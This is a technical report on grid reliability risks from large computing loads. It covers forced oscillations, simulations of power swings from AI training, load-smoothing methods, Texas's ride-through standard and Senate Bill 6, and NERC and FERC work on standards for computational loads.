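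Song and colleagues, citing NERC, report that in 2023 the power electronics at a data center in the Midwest were unintentionally cycling once a second, and that each pulse set off an 11 Hz oscillation in the grid. *Data Center Oscillation Isolation and Grid Support* (2026) describes the effect as a "ringdown", meaning that each oscillation died out before the next pulse. This was a forced oscillation, although the pulses were far slower than the mode they excited. A sharp enough pulse can excite a faster mode because it contains many harmonics.

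Dominion's 2022 recordings have a similar feature. The voltage dipped once a second for about ten seconds in every minute, and the larger dips set off ringing at 10 to 11 Hz. Mishra and colleagues thought the duty cycle of a data center might have caused the dips. The two cases may involve similar equipment, but neither account establishes this.

On October 25, 2024, a large load in Texas dropped by about 300 MW within a single scan of ERCOT's telemetry, although there had been no fault. Its demand had grown to about 330 MW over the previous week, and recordings showed that it had been oscillating before the drop. In tests a week later, the oscillation measured 50 MW from peak to peak at 23 Hz. It appeared when demand reached about 320 MW and stopped when the owner reduced demand. A firmware upgrade fixed the problem.

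*Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah et al., 2026) attributes the oscillations to the control loops that keep each power supply's internal voltage steady and its current in step with the grid. The strength of this feedback rises with the square of the current. In the paper's simplified model, roughly halving the current made a lasting oscillation die out, which fits what happened in the field. However, ERCOT had never received a model of the actual load, so the researchers had to tune theirs to oscillate near the observed frequency. The match therefore shows that the explanation is plausible but does not prove it.

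They also do not say what the load was. The term "large electronic load" covers both cryptocurrency miners and data centers, and their detailed simulation uses a model of a miner.

Fan and colleagues also mention an earlier case, from 2017, at Meta's data centers, where the current oscillated at 49 and 71 Hz. Those are 11 Hz below and above the grid's 60 Hz, so the power was probably oscillating at 11 Hz. Investigators identified voltage control in the server power supplies as a major cause.

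| Event | Frequency | Cause | Role of AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2017 | 11 Hz | Control of server power supplies | None identified |
| Dominion, 2022 | 14.7 Hz | Control of UPS input stage | None identified |
| Midwest, 2023 | 1 Hz pulses exciting 11 Hz | Unintended cycling of power electronics | None identified |
| Texas, 2024 | 23 Hz | Control of power supplies, old firmware | None identified; type of load not disclosed |
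| Dominion, 2025 | 0.4 Hz | Normal cycling of the load | Possible; type of computing not disclosed |

Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing on the grid, but they cite a NERC document from 2019, well before the large training clusters that drew the industry's attention. According to Mughees and colleagues, NERC issued an alert in May 2026 naming AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations. The alert was a judgment about risk, and the public record does not yet include a confirmed case of AI training causing such an oscillation.

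Other oscillations could also be going unnoticed. ERCOT's instruments first showed the Texas oscillation at 7.5 Hz and half its later size, and only higher-resolution data revealed the true frequency. An instrument that stores 30 readings a second records any oscillation faster than 15 Hz as a slower one. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) found that the usual grid sensors track slow swings very well but are unreliable for faster ones.

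It is also hard to predict which sites are at risk. *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (2026) tested each part of a simulated data center and found negative resistance in only one, a double-conversion UPS, which passes all power through its own electronics. The effect was worst when the UPS was lightly loaded, whereas the Texas load became unstable near its maximum. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1,000 MW data center on progressively weaker grids. The damping ratio of its main voltage mode fell from 23 to 15 percent, but every case within the model's operating limits remained stable.

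### Simulating a training load at its worst

Krajacic and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the University of Toronto, tested how large a power swing from AI training a grid could withstand. They added data centers with square-wave demand to three standard test grids and matched the frequency of the swings to each grid's weakest mode.

The first grid has a data center averaging 150 MW next to 1,350 MW of other demand. The researchers increased the data center's power swing in steps. When they raised it from 140 to 160 MW peak to peak, the voltage oscillations on the weakest version of the grid grew until the system collapsed. That version's oscillation mode had a damping ratio of 24.5 percent, which would pass the usual tests and gives a gain of only about 2. The simple theory assumes that the grid responds in proportion to the push, which is no longer true when the voltage moves far from normal.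 Versions of the grid two and three times as strong settled into steady oscillations under the same load.

That weakest version is an extreme case. The outside grid's short-circuit capacity, a measure of how firmly it can hold up the voltage, was 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for 1,500 MW of demand. The model also held the local generator's turbine at constant torque, so the turbine could not help.

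The researchers then cut the local generator's damping by 90 percent, and the grid became unstable at a power swing of about 82 MW. It could tolerate swings of 149 MW when the swings' frequency was 10 percent lower, and 273 MW when it was 10 percent higher.

On the second grid, the researchers set the generators' stabilizing controls so that one oscillation mode had a natural frequency of 0.62 Hz and a damping ratio of only 4.2 percent. A load with a 50 percent duty cycle produced a larger oscillation than one with a 25 or 75 percent duty cycle. A load cycling at 0.2 Hz also excited the mode through its third harmonic, 0.6 Hz, though less strongly. As the swings grew, the frequency that produced the largest oscillation fell to as low as 0.57 Hz. A utility that bans load cycling only at the mode's calculated frequency could therefore miss the most dangerous frequency.

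The third grid is the most realistic, with 14 generators in five regions and damping ratios of 10.6 and 12.3 percent for its two weakest modes. At the three worst locations, the oscillation stayed within bounds until the swing reached 63 to 66 percent of the total power drawn there. Two data centers in the same region nearly doubled the oscillation when they cycled in step and almost canceled it when half a cycle apart, so a scheduler could reduce or worsen the oscillation.

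### Do square waves overstate the danger?

A real training load is gentler than an ideal square wave. GPUs draw more than idle power while they exchange results, the length of each iteration varies slightly, and power-smoothing features soften the transitions, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), by the operators of a large cluster, found that racks drift out of step by milliseconds even within a synchronized job. This hardly affects a cycle that lasts seconds, but it makes the abrupt power changes that produce the high harmonics less sharp. In Krajacic and colleagues' own simulations, the square wave lost its shape as it passed through the UPS.

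The 2025 Dominion measurement suggests that the gap can be large. Demand at that site swung by 10 to 15 percent of its rated size, far below the 63 to 66 percent that the third test grid could tolerate. A 15 MW swing has a fundamental of less than 10 MW, even if it is a perfect square wave. However, this is only one site, and it may have been running several jobs at once or no training jobs.

Some of the other assumptions are plausible. A 50 percent duty cycle is the worst case, and some jobs come close to it. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few specialized parts of the network, can spend more than half of each iteration communicating. Most runs will miss the frequency of any particular oscillation mode, but developers start new runs all the time, and each one produces power swings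 at a new frequency and its harmonics.

The same 10 to 15 percent swing would be larger at a larger site, reaching 100 to 150 MW at a 1,000 MW campus. In January 2019, power swings of about 200 MW from a faulty plant in Florida caused a grid oscillation that stopped only when the plant went offline. Choukse and colleagues say the oscillation caused no serious disruption, but they expect the synchronized part of a large training load to grow well beyond 200 MW.

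A square wave is therefore a reasonable worst case for deciding where a data center may connect and how much its power draw may swing, but it is a poor forecast of a typical site's behavior. Better forecasts would need recordings from known training sites, labeled by job type, and few of those are public.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* notes that data centers running on their own generators can't easily rely on gas turbines alone, because they have no large grid to absorb the power swings from AI training.

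### Smoothing the load, and what it costs

Utilities can limit how fast a site's demand changes, how much it varies over short periods and how much of the variation falls at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of a sensitive range. Data center operators can meet these limits by raising demand during dips or by supplying the peaks from storage.

**Dummy computation.** Software can give GPUs dummy arithmetic to do whenever the real work pauses. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. It slows training by less than 5 percent, but the monitoring ties up CPUs. If the dummy program crashes, it can crash the training job too, and cloud companies need their customers' cooperation to install it.

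*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that the operators' power readings were too slow for this approach. Their program instead runs all the time and backs off when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the real job needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. The paper reports that the program removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the company has also deployed smoothing software on its existing machines. All of these programs smooth power demand by deliberately wasting electricity.

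Nvidia's GB200 chips can smooth their own power swings. The operator sets how quickly power may rise and fall, a minimum power level, and how long the chip should hold that level after the work stops. This works faster than software and does not depend on the customer. But when Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor of 90 percent of rated power on their recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. For a job averaging 100 MW, that is about 10 MW of extra power that does no computing.

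The feature cannot set the floor above 90 percent of rated power or the cap on brief peaks below 110 percent, so power can still vary by 20 percent of the rating. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the chips alone could not keep it within that limit.

The circuitry also wears out, and the GB200 has a counter to track the wear. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the typical five-year life of a GPU. Oracle says such features last one to two years, depending on use, and calls them impractical as a long-term solution. Both sources have an interest, since Nvidia engineers helped write the first assessment and Oracle was explaining why it built its own software.

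**Storage in the rack.** Batteries or capacitors can charge while the GPUs exchange results and discharge while they calculate. This wastes little energy and can lower the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, because a battery further upstream would leave the equipment between it and the rack exposed to the swings. Their evidence is a simulation. Storage can easily absorb fast swings, but slow ones require more of it, and enough storage to cover the start and end of a whole job would not be worth the space and money. They therefore recommend storage for the regular cycle and GPU smoothing for the ramps. Nvidia has since combined the two in its GB300 racks, which use a power cap, energy storage and deliberate GPU activity, according to its *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

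A large battery next to the data center could smooth longer power swings for the whole site. Azizi, Babaei and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Induced by AI Data Centers and Damping Enhancement*, studied a battery with grid-forming controls, which set their own voltage waveform instead of following the grid's. These controls let the battery damp oscillations as well. Such a battery is expensive, and constant charging and discharging wears it out faster, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes. That paper proposes a cheaper alternative, delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their cycles do not line up.

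Choukse and colleagues also want a backstop that monitors for dangerous frequencies and slows the computers down if it detects one. If that fails, it would disconnect part of the load. At a large site, this disconnection would itself be a sudden loss of demand, so operators would need to agree on it with the utility beforehand.

These measures might not have prevented the oscillations of 2022 and 2024, which came from control settings in UPS units and power supplies. This equipment can become unstable even when the computing load is steady. The Texas owner fixed the problem with new firmware, but only after the oscillation had appeared on the grid. To find such faults earlier, grid operators need accurate models of the equipment before it connects, and Fan and colleagues point out that the industry still has no accepted model for such loads.

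## Texas: a ride-through standard and a law on emergency disconnection

Large computing sites in Texas have dropped off the grid far more often than those in Virginia, though in smaller amounts. ERCOT counted 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large electronic loads cut their demand by more than 100 MW during a grid fault, according to Mughees and colleagues. The sites cut roughly 17 to 95 percent of their demand. ERCOT later put the total since the start of 2023 at 28, Utility Dive reports.

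Texas has had a binding ride-through standard for such sites since August 1, 2026. A separate law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, covers the opposite case, when the grid is short of power and large sites need to disconnect.

### The events behind the rule

Almost all the sites were cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT's slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) list three events at one industrial site with electronic motor drives, and one in June 2025 in which oil and gas sites dropped along with mines. All the other events involved only mines. Mines usually have no UPS, so their machines stop when the voltage dips. The Texas record is therefore poor evidence of how an AI data center would behave.

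*ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) shows that the same voltage dip affected individual sites very differently. On April 6, 2024, a fault in Far West Texas lowered the voltage at four mines to about 80 percent of normal for three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. Three of the mines stopped drawing power, and the fourth cut its demand by 24 percent. The 80 percent figure combines all three phases of the supply, and Gravois thinks the voltage on the faulted phase probably fell below 70 percent. Some sites may also have protection systems that ERCOT cannot see and that the sites' models leave out.

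The amount of demand lost also depends on the type of fault. In Central Texas, faults on a single phase removed 17 to 40 percent of the affected sites' demand, while two faults on all three phases removed about two thirds. One of the three-phase faults, on May 22, 2024, removed 432 MW of demand, the largest loss from electronic loads that ERCOT had observed by mid-2025.

ERCOT expects bigger losses because, as of its *FAQ* (2025), the most severe kind of fault, a three-phase fault, had not recently hit the 345 kV network near a large group of sites. In simulations, such a fault in West Texas disconnected 1,500 to 2,500 MW when all 3,055 MW of approved electronic load there was running.

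### Why Texas tolerates a smaller loss

Only a few direct-current lines link the Texas interconnection to its neighbors, so a surplus of power there cannot spread across half a continent, as the one in Virginia did, and fewer generators can absorb it.

On December 7, 2022, a breaker failed in West Texas, so a fault lasted 19 cycles (about 0.3 seconds) instead of the usual three or four. Hundreds of customers cut their demand by a total of about 1,560 MW. Most of this was ordinary industrial load, and ten large electronic sites accounted for only 162 MW. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover. When Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of load in 2024, the eastern grid's frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz. If both grids started at 60 Hz, the frequency moved five times as far in Texas.

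ERCOT is concerned that generators will trip if frequency rises too far, which would turn a surplus of power into a shortage and could start a cascade. During the 2022 event, 112 MW of thermal generation tripped. ERCOT's *Large Load Survey and Request for Information of Voltage Ride-Through Capabilities* (June 2025) gives about 2,600 MW as the most load the system could lose at once under certain conditions.

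That figure came from a simulation of the grid as it stood at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024. ERCOT chose the moment in its records when, at a moderate level of inertia, generators and batteries had the least room to reduce their output. It did not use the moment of lowest inertia because inertia tends to be low when wind and solar output is high, and those plants can reduce their output quickly. Batteries supplied 582 MW of the available reduction. The study assumed that the lost load stayed off.

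A straight line through the 2022 figures would put frequency at about 60.4 Hz after a loss of 2,600 MW of load. This is only a rough check, because the grid's response varies from hour to hour.

ERCOT now uses a limit of 3,200 MW. Its 2026 notices give only the new figure, without explaining the increase. ERCOT had planned to extend the study to more recent conditions, and batteries added since March 2024 may explain part of the increase.

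In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) simulated three-phase faults at 147 points on the grid and found four groups of sites that could each exceed the limit.

| Group | Main location | Approved capacity | Modeled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North Central Texas | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW |
| 2 | North Central Texas | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW |
| 3 | West Texas | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW |
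| 4 | West Texas | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW |

The losses should not be added together. The four capacities sum to about 25,000 MW, but the study covered only about 20,000 MW of large loads, so some sites must belong to more than one group. Cheng also assumed that every site was drawing its full approved capacity. No group was drawing as much as 3,200 MW in mid-2026, so the danger will come as the sites install more equipment.

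### What the standard requires

ERCOT proposed the ride-through standard on November 14, 2025, as Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request (NOGRR) 282, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it unanimously on July 9, 2026. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on a companion measure defines a large load as a site with a peak demand of at least 75 MW. A large load is a "large computational load" if at least half of its demand is computing, as in a data center or cryptocurrency mine. Earlier drafts used the term "large electronic load".

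ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on NOGRR 282 gives the full rule. It sets how long a site must stay connected at each voltage, measured where the site meets the grid:

| Voltage, percent of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120 | None |
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | No time limit |
| 80 to 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 | 0.15 seconds |

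A site can stay connected during a voltage dip without drawing full power. Between 80 and 90 percent of normal voltage, it may reduce its demand only in proportion to the dip. Below 50 percent, it may cut demand as far as it needs to. Between 50 and 80 percent, the rule depends on when the site completes its connection agreements. Sites that complete them by January 1, 2028 should reduce demand in proportion to the dip if their equipment can, and may otherwise cut it further. Sites that complete them later must either keep drawing power in proportion to the voltage or use a fast transfer scheme.

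After any of these dips, the site must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds of voltage recovering to 90 percent of normal. With a fast transfer scheme, the load must start returning within 0.25 seconds and reach 90 percent within 0.5 seconds.

Kang (2025) reports in *Status Update* that ERCOT tested the 50 percent threshold in simulations. When sites stopped drawing power at voltages below 80 percent, one severe fault briefly removed 7,251 MW of demand. With a 50 percent threshold, the same fault removed 3,100 MW, and frequency was steadier. Sites with roughly the proposed capability also stayed connected through all the critical faults tested, which numbered more than 30.

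The rule also bars a site from switching to backup power merely because its equipment has counted a certain number of voltage dips, if the site must ride through each of those dips individually. Such counting locked Virginia data centers onto backup power in 2024, when a fault produced six dips in 82 seconds. If a site's equipment cannot work without a counter, the site must ride through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

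The rules for high voltage are more lenient until January 1, 2028. Before then, a site may disconnect if voltage stays above 108 percent of normal for five seconds and its equipment needs protection. A second wave of transfers like the one PJM blamed on high voltage in July 2026 could therefore still be legal in Texas.

Sites must run without interruption while grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds when it is between 57.5 and 58.8 Hz or between 61.2 and 63 Hz.

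### Working through one dip

On August 27, 2024, a three-phase fault on a 138 kV line in Central Texas lasted three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. Voltage at one mine, which Gravois labels Load B, fell to 40.5 percent of normal. The mine's demand dropped from 367 MW to 132 MW.

At 40.5 percent, the standard requires a site to stay connected for 250 milliseconds. The dip lasted only 50, so a site under the rule could not disconnect. Because voltage was below 50 percent, it could reduce its demand as much as it needed to while the dip lasted, and a fall to 132 MW would be acceptable. Once voltage was back above 90 percent, it would have two seconds to reach

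0.9 × 367 MW ≈ 330 MW

With a fast transfer scheme, it would have half a second.

If a breaker had failed and the fault had lasted 19 cycles, as in December 2022, the dip would have lasted 317 milliseconds, exceeding the 250-millisecond limit, and the site would have been allowed to disconnect. If the voltage had fallen only to 60 percent, the limit would have been 500 milliseconds and the site would have had to stay connected.

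Cooling equipment may trip if a dip goes below 35 percent. If 60 MW of this site's 367 MW is cooling and all of it trips, the target becomes 90 percent of the remaining 307 MW, or about 276 MW.

Load B itself does not have to meet any of these limits. It was already operating when ERCOT proposed them.

### Sites the rule leaves out

A site is exempt if it was running, or had ERCOT's written approval to start, by November 14, 2025. To be exempt, a site still under development must have signed its connection agreements, funded the connection and told the utility to start building it by the same date. It also needs either an approved connection study or, if it did not require one, a start date before the end of 2026. A site loses its exemption if it later makes a change large enough to fall under ERCOT's connection-study rules.

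Huang (2026) says in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* that these exemptions cover most existing computational loads and many planned for the near future. None of the sites in Cheng's four groups has the capability that NOGRR 282 requires. The standard can therefore keep new sites from adding to the problem, but it does little about the load already connected or approved.

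For that load, ERCOT relies on operating limits. It may have to impose operating constraints if any of the four groups is likely to exceed 3,200 MW, according to its *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). ERCOT (2025) had already listed curtailment as a possibility for existing sites that cannot ride through a fault.

The risk that a large load will suddenly disconnect can also affect companies that own nearby power plants. These plants send their surplus out over a limited set of lines, and if the load disconnects, the power it was using flows onto those lines too. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered some transmission limits to leave room for this extra power. Generators behind those lines then have to produce less, even when no fault occurs.

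Huang also describes a proposed planning rule under which no single fault could cause the system to lose more than 3,200 MW of load. If a study found that one could, ERCOT and the utilities would first look for transmission improvements costing less than $200 million. If none worked, they could limit how much new load connects in the area or curtail sites in real time. Huang reports that new transmission would not be effective for most of the faults ERCOT tested, and neither would a new reserve service paid to reduce generation quickly. The proposal was still under discussion in August 2026, when ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026) suggested further changes.

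Even a site that meets the standard can use up part of the 3,200 MW. If the faulted line is the site's only connection, the site loses its supply regardless of its equipment. Under a preliminary method that Cheng describes, an 800 MW site with only one connection would leave 2,400 MW for neighbors that cannot ride through. Since 2025, a separate ERCOT rule has barred new projects from connecting in a way that lets one such failure disconnect more than 1,000 MW.

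Another rule, proposed in ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2026), would set requirements for models of large loads and provide for reviews of changes to existing computing sites that might affect ride-through. An ERCOT committee recommended the rule on August 6, 2026.

### What the industry objected to

The first dispute was over whether equipment could comply. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), the Data Center Coalition opposed a rapid rollout and asked for an engineering process before ERCOT set the requirements. The coalition also wanted separate treatment for cooling equipment, which ERCOT addressed in its own *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 27. The final rule makes an exception for cooling in the deepest voltage dips. ERCOT also raised the cap on the extra current a site may draw during a dip, from 125 percent of its normal maximum in the February draft to 150 percent.

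Some data centers may need only new firmware to comply. At the NERC conference, the equipment maker Schneider Electric said its traditional UPS units wait for one second of stable voltage after a deep dip, then return the load over ten seconds by default, which would miss the two-second deadline. With updated firmware, the same product family can return to 90 percent within 0.3 seconds, fast enough even for the half-second limit. These are the vendor's own figures, and other manufacturers' units may be harder to upgrade.

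Mines have a harder problem because they have no batteries to update. The Texas Blockchain Council put the cost of dedicated batteries at more than $1.6 million per megawatt, or at least $120 million for the smallest site under the rule. It also said it knew of no battery system successfully tested at the necessary scale.

There is a physical limit as well. Norouzi and Morel (2026), in *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads*, calculate how far grid voltage can fall before a site can no longer keep its internal voltage normal while drawing the same power. One of the two authors works for the data center developer Lancium. Utilities often support voltage with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains voltage without doing useful work. Even with unlimited reactive power, the lowest workable grid voltage is

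V = P × X / V<sub>L</sub>

where P is the site's power, X the reactance of its transformers and V<sub>L</sub> the voltage inside the site, all as fractions of their normal ratings. For P = 0.9, X = 0.2 and V<sub>L</sub> = 1, the result is 0.18, or 18 percent of normal. The practical limit is higher because the required current grows so large. ERCOT's rule covers dips deeper than this, but it lets a site stop drawing power during them, so the result is an argument for local batteries more than an argument against the rule.

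A second dispute was over the cut-off date. The Data Center Coalition first asked ERCOT to exempt projects up to January 1, 2027, and later proposed June 30, 2026. The power company Vistra proposed July 10, 2026. ERCOT kept November 14, 2025. Opponents called this retroactive because it covers projects that were under way before the rule existed. ERCOT replied that the rule applies only to conduct after it takes effect, and that the exemptions protect developers who had already committed their money.

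A legal objection could outlast the vote. Texas law lists the kinds of companies that must follow ERCOT's rules. The list includes utilities, electricity retailers and generators, but not ordinary customers. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a trade group, argued that ERCOT therefore has no authority over a factory or data center that only buys electricity. It wanted ERCOT to issue guidance and leave binding terms to the utilities. The Data Center Coalition also said the legislature had deliberately left customers off the list.

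ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of April 24 instead cite its general statutory duty to ensure grid reliability. ERCOT noted that it already regulates some companies missing from the list, and that separate utility rules could leave gaps in how a system-wide problem is handled. The commission's staff agreed that delegated authority was enough. ERCOT has the stronger practical case, because frequency is common to the whole grid and no single utility is responsible for it, but a court might still read the statute differently.

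### Enforcement and the first sites

The owner of a site that fails to ride through has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 days to submit a plan and then 180 days to carry it out, unless ERCOT allows longer. A weakness exposed by a fault could therefore remain for about a year. The failure does not bring an automatic fine, but if ERCOT finds an imminent risk to reliability, it can make the site disconnect until the owner shows that the site complies.

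In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) writes that the first facilities built to the standard were about to come online in November 2026. Cooper, who runs the power infrastructure developer ON.energy, argues that firm rules need not slow construction. The evidence that compliant sites will stay connected still comes from simulations and equipment tests. Henry reports that a draft NERC white paper nevertheless recommends the Texas rule as a baseline for wider requirements.

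### Senate Bill 6: disconnecting in a shortage

NOGRR 282 allows a site to disconnect as part of automatic load shedding or to provide a paid reserve service. Large customers help the grid by disconnecting during a power shortage, and Senate Bill 6 gives the authorities several ways to arrange this in advance.

The law also starts at 75 MW but covers other industries as well as computing. The commission may lower the threshold but had not done so, according to Compute Law Blog. A new large customer must tell its utility about any on-site backup generation, which the law defines as equipment that cannot export power to the grid and that, in total, can meet at least half of the site's demand. In a supply emergency, ERCOT can have such a customer run its generators or reduce its demand after reasonable notice.

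For sites that connect after December 31, 2025, the utility must also have procedures and any necessary equipment to curtail them during forced outages. Without this requirement, a data center with its own transmission connection could keep running while nearby homes lost power, because utilities usually rotate outages by switching off local distribution lines.

Unlike in the Virginia transfers, dispatchers would know beforehand roughly how much load will leave and when.

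As a third tool, the law directs ERCOT to competitively buy voluntary demand reductions from customers of at least 75 MW, for use when it expects an emergency. Participants get at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut demand when wholesale prices rise cannot take part, which keeps ERCOT from paying for reductions it would have received anyway.

Much of the commission's work in 2026 concerned which projects can connect to the grid. On March 12 it voted to publish a draft rule on connection standards, which is meant to avoid building transmission lines for projects that are never built. Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* calls the draft's financial and disclosure obligations substantial. Developers would have to post $50,000 of security per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW campus. Customers would also have to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas if approval of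 one would change, delay or cancel the other.

Requests to connect grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to 410 GW by March 2026, nearly five times ERCOT's record peak demand. The proposed security would total about $20 billion for the whole queue, so it would probably drive out many speculative requests. In June, the commission approved a process for handling requests in groups, starting with Batch Zero.

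In June, Governor Greg Abbott asked regulators to make sure that data center growth did not come at existing Texans' expense. The commission responded on July 17 with an account of the rules it had completed, those it was still working on and the changes it wanted from lawmakers in January 2027, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*.

ERCOT does not appear to have used its powers under the law to curtail large sites or order them onto backup power. The federal emergency orders that covered Texas in 2026 were issued under separate authority.

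## Federal reliability standards for computational loads

The Texas rule covers only one grid. NERC's standards apply nationwide, but data centers do not have to register with NERC. ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) points out that the standards therefore bind a 20 MW wind farm but not a 1,000 MW data center.

NERC has been working to close this gap since 2025. Its first standards for data centers passed an industry vote in October 2026, but they deal mainly with data, studies and communication. A federal requirement to ride through faults will take longer.

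### What the old standards left out

Grid planners have always assumed that customers will stay connected through ordinary disturbances. The New York State Reliability Council's *Reliability Risks for Large Loads* (2026) describes an expectation that they stay on through "reasonable" swings in voltage and frequency. Nobody had formally defined "reasonable" or made the expectation enforceable, so each site responds in its own way.

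In March 2026, a NERC working group published *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026). According to a summary by Kepuska (2026), of the consultancy TRC, the assessment found that no NERC standard required a large customer, or the company selling it electricity, to give grid operators data about the site. It also found that models of large loads were not accurate enough and that no standard protected the loads' control systems from intruders. The group's first recommendation was that NERC register a new type of organization, because those already registered could not manage the risks on behalf of large loads.

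### The 2025 alert and the survey

NERC can act faster through alerts, which have three levels. Level 1 alerts only provide information. Level 2 alerts recommend specific actions. Level 3 alerts, which need approval from NERC's board, list actions that NERC considers essential. Recipients must respond to Level 2 and Level 3 alerts (Dharmawardena, 2026, *Large Loads Action Plan*).

NERC issued a Level 2 alert on September 9, 2025, covering all large loads, including data centers, arc furnaces and hydrogen plants. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) lists the alert's five recommendations: set clear design and performance criteria, study each connection and its effect on the wider system, test sites before they enter service, agree on operating procedures, and include large loads in demand forecasts.

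RTO Insider (2026) reported that most organizations had not met these recommendations, based on the responses NERC received in January 2026. Many had no specific procedures for large loads, and many had no process for coordinating a site's protective equipment with the grid's. Some were waiting for their regional grid operator to act first.

Felter reports in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that utilities and grid operators broadly lacked direct contact with the owners and operators of large loads. This made it harder to obtain models or to find out what had happened after a disturbance. Connection agreements often left out design and performance criteria, so a utility that wanted a site to ride through a fault might have had no contract term requiring it.

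In March, NERC told FERC that it would speed up its work and file its first standards by the end of the year. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC also promised to issue a Level 3 alert in May to start reducing the risk while it wrote the standards.

### The seven essential actions

NERC issued that alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on May 4. It went to transmission owners, planners and grid operators, who had to acknowledge it by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. But the alert "does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions", and NERC cannot penalize anyone for ignoring them, although existing standards still apply. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that organizations "must implement" the actions, which overstates their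 legal force.

Most of the seven actions answer a failure that had already occurred in Virginia or Texas.

1. **Collect better models.** Planners should find out how each site's power supplies, cooling and backup systems behave, how fast its demand can change, and what the computers are for. At a minimum they should use a model called PERC1, which represents equipment that stops drawing power during a voltage dip and reconnects later. Neither Dominion nor ERCOT had a model of the equipment behind the oscillations of 2022 and 2024.

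2. **Study the loss of many sites at once.** Planners should identify faults that could make a group of data centers disconnect, and tell the grid operators who balance supply and demand how many megawatts would go. The Virginia transfers were losses of this kind, which planners had not prepared for.

3. **Restudy sites that change.** Planners should require a new review when a site grows, alters its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. The Texas load began to oscillate only after it had grown, so a study of the site at a smaller size could have missed the problem.

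4. **Test sites before they enter service.** Transmission owners should check that the finished site matches its model and, where possible, test it at full load and no load. They should also raise and lower the voltage by at least 10 percent with the computers running. This would catch wrong settings and faulty controls. But a 10 percent change is far milder than the dips in Virginia in 2024, so a site could pass and still disconnect in a real fault.

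5. **Prevent losses during ordinary faults.** Planners and transmission owners should make changes on the grid's side so that a fault cleared normally does not cut off data centers beyond the faulted equipment. This target excludes "customer-initiated load reductions", NERC's term for cases in which a site's own equipment takes it off the grid, as in Northern Virginia. For those, transmission owners should work with customers "where possible" to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows.

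6. **Install fault recorders.** Transmission owners should record continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance. ERCOT's ordinary instruments had misread the 2024 oscillation.

7. **Set up direct communication.** Grid operators should be able to reach the people running a data center and give them instructions in time to prevent an emergency. They could also use this contact to manage reconnection, which took hours in Virginia in 2024.

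The fifth action shows the limits of the alert. The cheapest fix for a load transfer is often to change a setting inside the data center, but NERC could address the alert only to utilities and grid operators.

NERC asked recipients to report by August 3 how much work each action would take, whether they already did it and, if not, when they would start. The options for a start date ranged from 2026 to "beyond 2028". Recipients could also answer that they had no plans to change, but they had to explain why. NERC's rules require it to combine the US responses into an anonymized report for FERC.

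### FERC makes the deadline binding

On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest Virginia transfer, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for computational loads. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) required NERC to file its first standards and definitions by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC also expected the rules for registering data centers by December 31, 2026.

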